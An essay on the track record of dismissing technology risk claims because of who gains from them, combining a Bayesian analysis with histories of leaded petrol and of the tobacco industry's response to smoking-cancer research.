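# The track record of dismissing technology risk claims by the claimants' motives

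## Judging a risk claim by who gains from it, and how to score the result

When people disagree about whether a technology is dangerous, they often ask who gains if the public believes one side. A manufacturer profits when buyers think its product is safe, while a consultant, campaigner or research group may profit when people think a technology is dangerous. Asking who gains can easily lead to motive-based dismissal, which means rejecting or discounting a claim because of what the claimant stands to gain, without examining the evidence for it.

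Judging a risk claim by who gains from it sometimes works. On 4 January 1954, a group of 14 American tobacco companies and trade associations ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million readers. It was titled *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (TIRC, the industry's new research committee, 1954). Experiments on mice had just drawn publicity to the theory that smoking causes lung cancer. The companies conceded that doctors of professional standing had run the experiments, but denied that cancer researchers regarded them as conclusive (the text is reproduced in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*). A reader who gave the advertisement no weight because it came from the tobacco industry was nearer the truth than a reader who believed it.

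The same argument has also failed badly. Critics of climate science have long charged that researchers warn about global warming because alarm brings in grants. But human activity is warming the planet, and *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 97% for the share of climate scientists who agree that it is. Agreement among the accused doesn't answer the charge by itself, so the answer has to come from the temperature record. Anyone who dismissed the warning because of the grants ended up further from the truth.

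Both arguments move from whether the claimant had the alleged interest to whether the claim was true. Learning whether a person or company had that interest can leave a question about lungs or the atmosphere unanswered.

### Terms and the scoring rule

A warning is a claim that a technology is or may be dangerous. A reassurance is a claim that it is safe, or that its danger is unproven. An interest is a financial, career or political gain that the claimant gets if people believe the claim. People who make either kind of claim can have an interest in it. This does not imply bad faith, since many people sincerely believe claims they gain from.

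When a speaker stands to gain from a claim, listeners can discount the claim or reverse it. Discounting means giving it little weight, so that belief stays near where it was. Reversal means treating it as evidence that its opposite is true. If cigarette companies say smoking is safe, a listener who discounts the claim concludes "I've learned nothing", while one who reverses it concludes "it must be deadly". People confuse the two in large part because both tend to be expressed in conversation as "well, they would say that".

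Logic textbooks classify the cruder versions of this reasoning as circumstantial *ad hominem*, the fallacy of answering an argument by pointing to the arguer's self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of a factory owner whose studies find the factory's pollution within legal limits. The studies serve the owner's interests, and they may still be sound. But Douglas Walton, who wrote a book on such arguments, held that people use them fairly in some settings and fallaciously in others.

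We ask three questions about each historical case. Was the alleged interest real? Did the claim prove true? Did considering the speaker's motive bring a listener nearer the truth than treating the speaker as someone with no stake in the matter would have? We score the dismissal as helpful if it brought the listener nearer the truth, misleading if it took the listener further away, and mixed if it did one for part of the claim and the other for the rest.

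The 1954 advertisement is easy to score. The companies stood to gain from their reassurance, which was false, so dismissing it helped. The climate warning was true, so dismissing it misled people, and would have done so even if every climate scientist had been motivated by grant money.

Under this rule, the third answer follows from the second when a claim isn't divided into parts. A dismissal can only lower belief in the claim, so it helps if the claim is false and misleads if it is true. The score for a single case therefore adds little to knowing whether the claim was true. Comparing cases is more useful because it can show whether claims tend to be false when the claimant has a real interest in them, as people who say "follow the money" assume.

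### What Bayes' rule permits

How much weight should an interested statement get? Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, proposed grading arguments by strength with Bayes' theorem instead of sorting them into valid ones and fallacies. The theorem is a formula for revising a degree of belief when new evidence arrives. For a listener who hears somebody call a product safe, it reads:

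P(harmful, given "safe") = P("safe" if harmful) × P(harmful) ÷ P("safe")

The last term is the overall chance that the speaker says "safe", whether or not the product is harmful. How much the statement tells us depends on how likely the speaker is to say "safe" when the product is harmful, compared with when it is not. If those two probabilities are nearly equal, the statement carries almost no information, whoever makes it.

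Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a product is harmful. The maker has a strong motive to call it safe, and would do so with probability 0.90 if it were harmful and 0.99 if it were not. Among a thousand such products, the makers would call 270 of the 300 harmful ones safe, and 693 of the 700 harmless ones. Of those 963 reassurances, 270 would be false, so hearing one lowers the listener's estimate of harm from 30% to 28%.

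Now suppose an independent tester says "safe" instead. The tester would say this with probability 0.10 if the product were harmful and 0.90 if it were not. Out of the thousand products, the tester would pass 30 harmful ones and 630 harmless ones. Hearing "safe" from the tester therefore lowers the probability of harm from 30% to 30 out of 660, or about 4.5%.

| Who speaks, and what they say | Chance of saying it if the product is harmful | Chance of saying it if it is harmless | Belief in harm afterwards (from 30%) |
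|---|---|---|---|
| Maker: "safe" | 0.90 | 0.99 | 28% |
| Independent tester: "safe" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4.5% |
| Maker: "harmful" | 0.10 | 0.01 | 81% |
| Independent tester: "harmful" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 79% |
| Consultant who always warns: "harmful" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30% |

The maker's admission, in the third row, is a statement against interest, meaning a claim that harms the claimant if people believe it. On these numbers, it is slightly stronger evidence than the independent tester's warning, because a maker would rarely say this about a harmless product. So a claimant's motive can also be a reason to believe a claim, which people who use motive only to dismiss claims tend to forget.

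The consultant in the last row sells protection against the danger and would warn of it whether or not it existed, so the warning should leave the listener's estimate unchanged at 30%. The consultant's fee is a good reason to ignore the warning, but it has no bearing on whether the product is dangerous. Someone who reasons "he's paid to say it's dangerous, so there's no danger" also ignores whatever made 30% a reasonable starting point.

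A self-interested claim is evidence against itself only if the speaker is *more* likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. Suppose a maker usually keeps quiet about harmless products, because nobody has asked, and advertises safety mainly when there is trouble. If it calls a harmful product safe with probability 0.90 and a harmless one safe with probability 0.50, its reassurance raises belief in harm from 30% to about 44%. The tobacco companies probably would not have bought a page in 400 newspapers if nothing had prompted them, but what prompted them was a set of published mouse experiments. A reader who already knew about those experiments would be counting the same evidence twice by treating the advertisement as a further sign of harm. Usually, a maker with a harmless product is at least as keen to call it safe as a maker with a harmful one, so the reassurance is not evidence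 of harm.

The number of people making a claim matters less than whether they are independent. Two independent testers who both say "safe", without copying each other, lower the estimated probability of harm to about 0.5%. Independent agreement, meaning the same conclusion from people who do not share the claimant's interest, is strong evidence because each tester could have said otherwise. Fourteen tobacco companies and associations behind one advertisement add very little to what one company would have said, because they all have the same motive.

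All of this applies to claims made without supporting data. If the speaker provides data, a listener can check the data, and motive then matters only for judging whether the speaker faked or selectively reported them.

### How well interest predicts what people say

The probabilities above are invented, but researchers have measured some real ones. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California collected 106 reviews, published from 1980 to 1995, on whether passive smoking harms health. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, 94% of the reviews by authors with tobacco-industry ties concluded that it does not. Working back from the totals, about 13% of the other reviews did. Passive smoking is harmful, so these figures are rough counterparts of the 0.90 and 0.10 in the table. The other column can't be filled in, because nobody can observe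 what the same authors would have written if passive smoking were harmless. Presumably nearly all the industry-tied authors would have called it harmless, so their conclusions carried almost no information. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded the research, so most readers could not have known from the article alone whether to discount its conclusion.

The pattern extends beyond tobacco companies. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline* (2021) examined opinion pieces about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Of the 80 pieces whose authors had conflicts of interest or that a drug company had paid for, 67 were positive, compared with 55 of the other 141. A reader could use these counts to predict an author's position quite well, but not to tell which side was right about the drug.

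It also matters which conclusion the funder would gain from. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (2016) examined reviews on artificially sweetened drinks and weight. Of the 22 reviews by authors with food-industry conflicts, 18 reached favourable conclusions, against 4 of the 9 by authors without. Competing industries had funded all four of the conflicted reviews that came out unfavourable, so a reader who knew only that those four were industry-funded would have corrected for bias in the wrong direction. Five of the favourable reviews, all by authors with conflicts, had results that contradicted their own conclusions. A reader who dismissed those five outright would have missed what could be learned by skipping the conclusions and reading the results.

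### What listeners actually do with a motive

Experiments on how people respond to an alleged conflict of interest have had mixed results. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Ralph Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students and then 199 American adults a series of unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that an ingredient in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants then read that the study had no control group, and others that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years. On a six-point scale, the students' support for the claims fell by an average of 0.63 points after an attack on the evidence and 0.59 after an allegation of a conflict of interest. Among the adults, the drops were 0.57 and 0.83. The difference between the two kinds of attack was not statistically significant in either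 group.

It is tempting to read this as plain irrationality, and I don't think the design supports that reading.

The participants had only the scientist's word to judge by, and under Bayes' rule a paid consultant's word is much weaker evidence. It is harder to tell whether they simply gave the claim less weight or treated the consultant's word as evidence that the claim was false. The data can't distinguish the two, because Barnes and colleagues measured each drop from the support a claim got when it was presented alone and did not ask what participants believed before they read it.

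van Antwerpen and colleagues found people making the opposite mistake. Their participants read short news items in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable, and the researchers varied whether the dissenter had a stake, such as a job with a producer of weight-loss pills. Students believed the original claim slightly more when the dissenter had an interest (6.06 against 5.67 on a ten-point scale). In two broader online samples, of 110 and 105 people, the interest made no significant difference to belief in the claim. The second of those samples, all Australians, did trust the dissenter less when he or she had a stake, and then failed to carry that over to the claim. The cue was subtle, just an affiliation in passing, whereas Barnes and colleagues spelled the conflict out in a sentence of its own. That may explain much of the gap: people seem to react strongly to an interest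 when somebody points at it, and to overlook it otherwise.

### The limits of scoring by hindsight

Cases become famous because of how they ended. In the earlier example of a thousand products, interested makers issued 963 reassurances and 693 of them were true, but historians rarely write about a harmless product whose maker called it harmless. A historian who collected only scandals would draw every case from the 270 false reassurances and conclude that makers are always wrong. Warnings have a similar problem, since people remember the ones that proved right and the occasional spectacular false alarm (a warning that later evidence showed to be mistaken) and forget most of the rest. A handful of well-known cases can therefore show that motive-based dismissal can help or mislead, but not how often it does either.

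A good method can also score badly. If the product in the worked example turns out to be harmless, the listener who discounted the maker's claim because of its motive, and put the chance of harm at 28%, scores worse than the listener who treated the maker as an independent tester and put it at 4.5%. The first listener still reasoned correctly from the evidence available at the time.

When people act on a warning and the harm never arrives, it is hard to tell averted harm from a false alarm. Reassurances mostly don't have this problem. The standard example is the year 2000, which began quietly after years of repairs to how computers handled dates. Scoring such a case requires evidence of what would have happened without the preventive work, such as results from places that did less of it, and that evidence is usually fairly weak.

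Finally, one claim often contains several. A warning may assert that a danger exists, that it is large, that it will arrive soon and that a particular remedy is the right one, and the speaker may stand to gain only from the remedy. The 1954 advertisement also combined several claims. Its sponsors questioned the research, assured customers that cigarettes were safe and promised to support impartial studies. Their doubt that mouse experiments alone could settle a question about human lungs was defensible, but their assurance of safety was false. When some parts of a claim hold up and others don't, each part needs its own score, and the total should be "mixed".

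## Leaded petrol and its makers' reassurances, 1921 to 2021

Leaded petrol contains a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound that makes engines run more smoothly. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, and for about forty years nearly all the research on whether it harmed the public came from the companies that made it. They wrongly said it was safe. Officials would have been closer to the truth if they had discounted these claims because the companies had an interest in selling it, but few did.

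### The additive and the factory deaths

Car engines of the early 1920s suffered from knock, the rattle an engine makes when its fuel ignites too early. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped knock, which allowed the company to build more powerful engines. General Motors and its partners, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey, sold the leaded fuel as Ethyl. According to Needleman and Gee's 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the new Ethyl Corporation kept the word "lead" out of its name and its sales literature.

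Warnings about leaded petrol began before it went on sale. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, wrote to the US Public Health Service that the lead additive would be "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. A director at the Service advised against testing the additive's risk, saying that tests might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He suggested relying on the industry's data.

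When the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont's chairman whether anyone had considered leaded petrol's effects on public health, Midgley answered for the companies. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'gift of God'?*, quote his reply that they had given the question "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". Even so, he was confident that the average street would hold too little lead to detect.

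General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, which put a government name on the results. By June 1924 the contract let the company see manuscripts for "comment and criticism". Two months later Ethyl asked to add "approval", which gave it a veto over the bureau's findings. Bureau staff wrote "ethyl" instead of "lead" even in their own letters.

Over a few days in late October 1924, the additive killed five of the 49 men who processed it at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey. It severely poisoned another 35, who suffered tremors, palsies and hallucinations. At least six more men had died at plants in Deepwater, New Jersey, and Dayton, Ohio. Deepwater's workers called their plant the House of the Butterflies, because poisoned men snatched at insects that were not there. The companies blamed careless workers. Midgley washed his hands in the additive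 in front of reporters to persuade them it was harmless, a year after taking a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning.

The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines announced that it had found no danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, called its report "inadequate", and he and other critics thought the tests were too short and used too few animals. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, objected that the experimental conditions were unsuitable and that General Motors was paying for the work. Readers could check his objection to the conditions against the report itself, and the company's funding was a reason to do so.

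### The conference of May 1925

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought manufacturers, trade unionists and health scientists to Washington to discuss the additive. The companies argued that industrial progress depended on it and that every innovation carries some risk. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading US authority on lead, granted that a company might control conditions inside a factory, but asked "how are you going to control the whole country?"

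The companies stood to gain a great deal. Ethyl owned the patents on using tetraethyl lead in petrol, and the main alternative, alcohol, would probably have earned much less. Midgley knew alcohol worked, because in 1921 he had driven a car from Dayton to Indianapolis on a 30% blend. He praised the fuel to his fellow engineers, though he thought making it from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. By April 1925, with money already invested in lead, he and his superior Charles Kettering were saying that no other material known to science would do the job. Anyone who had read the engineers' published discussion could have disproved this without mentioning profits.

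The leading critics had less to gain, and Henderson lost by speaking out. He had turned down General Motors' invitation to study the additive, and he later refused to join the Bureau of Mines project. Soon after that refusal, his contracts with the Bureau and with Standard Oil ended. Other critics did have a stake. The Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, organised around this kind of scandal. C. W. Deppe, who owned a competing car company, asked whether the Bureau of Mines existed for the benefit of General Motors and the oil companies. His rivalry was a reason to discount his complaint, but the Bureau's contract with General Motors supported it.

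Some of the industry's interests were hidden. Colleagues took Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health for an independent expert. He wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* supporting the claim of "complete safety" for the public, but Rosner and Markowitz found a letter he had signed as a consultant to Ethyl. Readers of the editorial could not allow for his interest because they did not know about it. Readers of passive-smoking reviews had the same problem, since three quarters of the articles did not say who had funded them.

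Hayhurst wrote privately that he could "quite agree" with a federal scientist who wanted the public to stop using lead, but feared that human progress could not go on under such restrictions. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive for Ethyl, told a government official in confidence that he was "convinced that there is some hazard". Either remark would have been stronger evidence than the same words from Henderson if it had been made in public, because the speaker would have been going against his own interest.

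Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of seven scientists investigated at public expense. The following January, Howell, Chesney and colleagues (1926) concluded in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. They had studied 252 people: 77 drivers and 57 garage workers who used leaded fuel, 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who did not, and 61 men from factories with serious exposure to lead dust. They also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease that their short study could not detect, and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the investigation.

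The Public Health Service never did the follow-up research. Sales resumed in 1926, and newspapers reported that the committee had cleared the product.

### Kehoe's argument, and who paid for it

The research went instead to Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati whom Kettering had hired in 1924 to investigate the factory hazards. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors gave $130,000 to start a laboratory there. Kehoe directed it and was also Ethyl's medical director. The lead industry financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except for one dollar a year, which came from the university, as Nriagu (1998) recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*.

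Kehoe's argument began with the claim that lead in the human body is natural. At the Dayton plant he compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with men who did other jobs, found lead in both groups, and concluded that its presence alone was not a sign of poisoning. Critics at the 1925 conference pointed out that everybody in the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted that this objection had merit and looked for people far from any industry, in a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the villagers too, and took this as proof that it was a normal part of the body. But Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead.

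He then argued that there is a threshold below which lead does no harm. His experiments on volunteers suggested that people usually excrete as much lead as they take in, so lead from a small, steady intake would not keep building up in the body. He put the danger level for young children at 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, and thought that air with about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre was safe to breathe. He defined poisoning as an illness with recognisable symptoms, which excluded a child who only learned a little more slowly.

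The last part of the argument put the burden of proof on the critics. In 1925 Kehoe promised that if anyone showed "an actual hazard" from the fuel, the companies would stop distributing it "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful material on the basis of opinion. The promise committed Ethyl to very little, though it sounded fair. Sales could continue until someone proved that lead was harmful, and the public bore the risk in the meantime. Hardly anyone outside the industry had money to look for that proof. Kehoe told the president of his university that the laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead.

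Having one funder also made the evidence look stronger than it was. In the earlier example, a maker's claim that its product was safe lowered a listener's estimate of the probability of harm only from 30% to 28%. Suppose the maker's laboratory then publishes twenty papers with the same conclusion. A listener who counts them all as a single claim stays at 28%, while one who counts each paper as independent evidence, using the same probabilities each time, ends up at about 6%.

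A British government committee took advice from Kehoe and Cumming and concluded in 1930 that leaded petrol posed no risk even to police officers directing traffic. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl petrol, which it declared "entirely safe" for motorists and the public. By the early 1970s American cars were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year.

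### How Patterson showed that "normal" was contaminated

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had used lead isotopes to work out that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he filtered the laboratory's air, purified the water and chemicals, and put his staff in gowns and masks. He could then measure much smaller traces of lead than Kehoe could, because Kehoe's instruments and chemicals were contaminated with it.

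In a 1965 paper, Patterson estimated that without human industry, air would contain about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. The air of American cities contained more than 1 microgram, roughly 2,000 times as much. He estimated that the average American's body held about 100 times the natural amount of lead or more, and called this "severe chronic lead insult", a phrase that Caltech quotes in its history of his work.

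Kehoe had called the levels he found everywhere "normal", and people took this to mean natural and therefore harmless. Patterson proposed calling them "typical" and keeping "natural" for the amounts present before human contamination. The Dayton workers and the Mexican farmers had lead levels that were typical for where they lived but not natural. Kehoe had been comparing heavily contaminated people with less contaminated people, which would hide much of any harm lead was doing to both groups.

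Kehoe was right that the villagers had lead in their bodies. A reader who dismissed his papers because Ethyl had paid for them would have avoided his conclusion but missed useful evidence of how far the contamination had spread.

The journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper. He recommended publishing it so that others could see its faults, and besides raising scientific objections, he suggested that Patterson might be a "passionate supporter of a cause". Dismissing Patterson's warning because of that supposed motive would have been a mistake. Judging him by his funding would also have been misleading, because he had a substantial contract with the American Petroleum Institute, an oil-industry body. In a 1992 letter to Needleman, Patterson wrote that visitors from Ethyl had offered him research money in return for favourable results, and that the Institute and the Public Health Service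 both ended their support after that meeting. This account rests on Patterson's word.

Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart before a US Senate subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe said that humans had always absorbed lead, which was true but did not address how much they absorbed. He also said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not risen since 1937 despite heavier traffic. Needleman notes that the early samples came disproportionately from industrial sites, which may explain this, and Patterson produced figures from a separate national monitoring network that showed a rise. When asked whether other doctors shared his certainty, Kehoe replied that he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive.

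Patterson had shown that ordinary people were contaminated with lead. He suspected the lead was hurting them but had not measured any injury, so Kehoe's threshold could still have been right.

### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Evidence against the threshold came from *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption* (1975), which examined children who lived near a smelter and had no symptoms. The 46 with more lead averaged 48 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood, and the 78 in the comparison group averaged 27, both far below Kehoe's danger line. The group with more lead had lower performance IQ, the part of the score that depends least on language.

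Herbert Needleman, a physician who studied children's development, measured lead in children's milk teeth, which store it over years, whereas blood mostly reflects recent exposure. His team collected teeth from more than 2,000 children. *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children* (Needleman, Gunnoe and colleagues, 1979) compared 58 children at the high end of the range with 100 at the low end. The cut-offs were 27 parts per million or more and under 5.1, according to The Pump Handle, a public-health blog. The high-lead children did significantly worse on an IQ test, measures of attention and three other tests of how they processed speech and sound. None of the 39 other variables the researchers checked explained the differences. Teachers also rated the two groups' classroom behaviour markedly differently.

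Needleman and Gee put the IQ difference at about five points, which the industry called small. It may be small for one child, but across a population it changes how many people have very low or very high scores. IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100, with about 2.3% of people scoring below 70 and the same share above 130. If the whole distribution moves down by five points, about 4.8% score below 70 and about 1% above 130.

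In the early 1990s Claire Ernhart of Case Western Reserve University and Sandra Scarr of the University of Virginia accused Needleman of misconduct. According to Education Week (1992), Ernhart complained that he had left out data from about 100 children and had not properly allowed for other influences on intelligence. The federal Office of Research Integrity investigated for three years. According to Education Week's *Health Column* (1994), it found errors in his published accounts and said that he had misrepresented his work in several articles, but it did not find him guilty of scientific misconduct. Needleman told Goodman, in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, that he had "no original ideas" while the case was pending.

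The accusers had a link to the lead industry through a co-author's law firm. They published their account, *On Being a Whistleblower* (Ernhart, Scarr and Geneson, 1993), with David Geneson of Hunton & Williams, whose lawyers had helped to staff Ethyl's defence group in the 1970s. This link does not show that the industry paid Ernhart or Scarr, or prompted their complaint.

Dismissing the accusers because of that link would score as mixed. It would have been wrong about the errors, which were real, but right to reject the doubt the charges raised about whether low levels of lead harm children at all. Later studies of other children settled that question. In an international analysis published in 2005, which pooled data on seven groups of children, IQ was about six points lower at a blood lead of 10 micrograms per decilitre (100 millilitres) than at levels below 1. Needleman was one of its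 16 authors, so it was not independent of him, but it used data from different children and would stand even if his 1979 paper had been worthless.

### How lead left petrol

Lead came out of American petrol only partly because of the science. In 1970 General Motors announced it would fit catalytic converters to its new cars to meet the Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, and General Motors had sold its stake in Ethyl in 1962, so the company that had introduced leaded petrol now stood to gain from ending it.

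The Environmental Protection Agency also wanted a rule based on health, and in this case officials did take a source's interests into account. In 1972 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, delivered a report on lead in the air. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes how the agency declined to base its health assessment on that report because a number of panel members, consultants and contributors had ties to the oil and lead-additive industries. The agency discounted the report but did not treat it as proof of harm, and it looked elsewhere for evidence.

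When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed cutting lead in petrol, it estimated that the change would require an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. In a full-page advertisement in December 1973, the industry claimed it would take a million, about 33 times as much. Ethyl and DuPont sued the agency and won at first, but lost on appeal in 1976.

The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976. By 1991, with lead almost gone from American petrol, the figure was 3.2, and by 2000 it was 2.0. If the old level had been natural, taking lead out of petrol could not have lowered it this far. Some of the fall came about because manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans and lead in household paint. An estimate from 2002, which Needleman and Gee cite, valued the resulting gain in IQ at between $100 billion and $300 billion for each year's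 births in the United States, though putting a price on IQ points involves a lot of guesswork.

Leaded petrol lasted longer elsewhere, and Kehoe's argument remained in use after his death. The Oxford Lead Symposium quotes Associated Octel, a British manufacturer of the additive, as describing lead in 1995 as "a naturally occurring toxin, as are alcohol, sugar and salt". In 2010 courts convicted two former Octel executives of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep allowing the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

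### Would motive have been enough in 1925?

The makers had an interest in selling leaded petrol, and their reassurance was false, so dismissing it would have helped. It is less clear whether anyone in 1925 could have settled the matter by looking at motive alone.

Someone who discounted the makers' word in 1925 still had good reason to worry. Doctors had long known that lead was a slow, cumulative poison, and the additive had just injured or killed most of the men at one plant. But this evidence concerned high doses, and nobody had good data on traces in street air. Most of the health experts at the conference, including Henry Vaughan, the president of the American Public Health Association, thought it unfair to ban the fuel without proof, and the publicly funded committee let sales go ahead. Someone who ignored Ethyl and trusted only that committee would have accepted leaded petrol in 1926,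 perhaps with some unease about the warnings in its report.

People could have used Ethyl's motive to choose who should do the next study. Hamilton had asked for an investigation by a public body "beyond suspicion", and the committee wanted the government to keep paying for research. Anyone who saw that Ethyl would profit from one answer could agree with them without first deciding whether leaded petrol was dangerous. Patterson's methods probably could not have come much sooner, but a study of children's test scores perhaps could have. In 1943 two doctors, Byers and Lord, reported lasting brain damage and antisocial behaviour in children who had had lead poisoning, but the US federal government did not put significant money into studying the effects of smaller doses until the 1970s.

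## Cigarettes and the industry's reassurances, 1950 to 2006

Unlike the makers of leaded petrol, cigarette makers never controlled the research on their product, because outside researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer before the companies organised a reply. The companies then paid for their own research, some of it competent, and supported scientists who doubted the evidence. People were right to discount those scientists' conclusions, but some of their data and arguments were sound.

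### Doll and Hill's 1950 study

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained part of the rise, and polluted air and tobacco were the main suspected causes of the rest. *Medicine and the Public* recounts that Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council held a conference on the problem in February 1947. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill planned their study that year.

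They chose a case-control design, which starts with people who already have a disease and compares their past with that of similar people who don't. Twenty London hospitals reported their lung-cancer patients. Four almoners (hospital social workers) interviewed these patients and, for each one, a patient of the same sex and five-year age group who didn't have cancer, usually in the same hospital. The study included 709 patients with lung cancer and 709 controls. It defined a smoker as anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. To check people's memories, the almoners questioned 50 of the controls again at least six months later, and the two sets of answers agreed well enough to show general trends.

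The main results, from Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, were:

| Group | With lung cancer | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Men who were non-smokers | 2 of 649 (0.3%) | 27 of 649 (4.2%) |
| Women who were non-smokers | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Male smokers on 25 or more cigarettes a day | 168 of 647 (26%) | 84 of 622 (13.5%) |

The men with lung cancer included 647 smokers and 2 non-smokers, compared with 622 smokers and 27 non-smokers among the controls. If smoking and lung cancer were unrelated, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Dividing the first group's ratio of smokers to non-smokers by the second's gives an odds ratio of about 14. That figure is very imprecise because only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, but the same pattern appears among heavy smokers, in much larger numbers.

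Other studies supported Doll and Hill's finding. According to *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005), researchers published five case-control studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer within nine months. In one of them, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that only 1.3% of 605 American men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other hospital patients. The researchers reached their conclusions independently and had no obvious commercial motive.

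### The research committee of 1954

In December 1953, after the publicity about the mouse experiments, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, and he persuaded them that supporting science would be better than shunning it, as Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

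The *Frank Statement* of January 1954 announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity". It also claimed that the statistics against smoking could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. That was a fair objection to evidence that two national trends had risen together, but a poor one to Doll and Hill's study, which had compared patients of the same age in the same hospitals. Car exhaust, for example, could explain their result only if smokers had breathed far more of it than non-smokers.

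The committee sustained doubt by funding real science. Its scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, thought heredity important in cancer, and many of its grants went to basic questions about how the disease arises. An honest study might find, for example, that a virus causes tumours in chickens. That result is about equally likely whether or not smoking causes lung cancer, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change anyone's belief about smoking. But it would add to the list of possible causes of cancer, which the companies could cite when they said that nobody knew the cause. Because there is always more to learn about cancer, they could also call for more research indefinitely while people went on buying cigarettes.

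Braun and colleagues counted 8,077 articles published up to January 2022 with at least one author from a tobacco company or institute. Chemistry was the largest subject, while public health and cancer research each made up barely 1% of the subject listings. This fits the idea that the companies mostly studied other things, but it is weak evidence about the committee. China's state tobacco company contributed to almost a third of the articles. The count also misses most of the committee's grants to university scientists, because the database didn't systematically record who funded a paper until August 2008.

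When the companies did study smoking directly, critics could judge the work by its methods. The American Tobacco Company produced two studies of tobacco workers, who smoked heavily, and reported no extra deaths. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the committee behind the US Surgeon General's 1964 report rejected both for "major defects". The company had compared its workforce with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and had no record of which workers smoked. These objections did not depend on who had funded the studies. The committee relied instead on seven studies that followed people over time, in which smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.

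### Fisher's hidden cause

The most distinguished doubter was Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist who had worked out much of the theory of experiments. He smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, the British industry's research body. Anyone who wanted to ignore him could cite either fact, but his argument still needed an answer because its logic was correct.

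Fisher (1958) wrote in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* that when two things go together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or some third thing may cause both. In a farm trial, the experimenter can rule out the last two explanations by assigning treatments to plots at random, because then nothing about a plot can influence which treatment it gets. Nobody could do that with cigarettes, because it would mean forbidding a thousand teenagers to smoke and forcing another thousand to smoke thirty a day.

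Fisher had read that nineteen investigations confirmed Hill's findings, and he answered that they were "mere repetitions of evidence of the same kind". His objection was reasonable, because repeating a comparison reduces the error due to chance but does not remove the effect of a hidden common cause. Nineteen studies with the same weakness can therefore all be wrong, as can fourteen tobacco companies with the same motive.

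Ronald Fisher suggested that the slight inflammation that begins years before lung cancer shows might lead people to smoke. He also suspected a common genetic cause. In letters to *Nature* in 1958, he reported that in a group of male twins, about half of the non-identical pairs differed clearly in their smoking habits, but only about a quarter of the identical pairs did. This suggested that genes influence smoking. If the same genes also made people prone to lung cancer, smokers would get it more often even if smoke were harmless.

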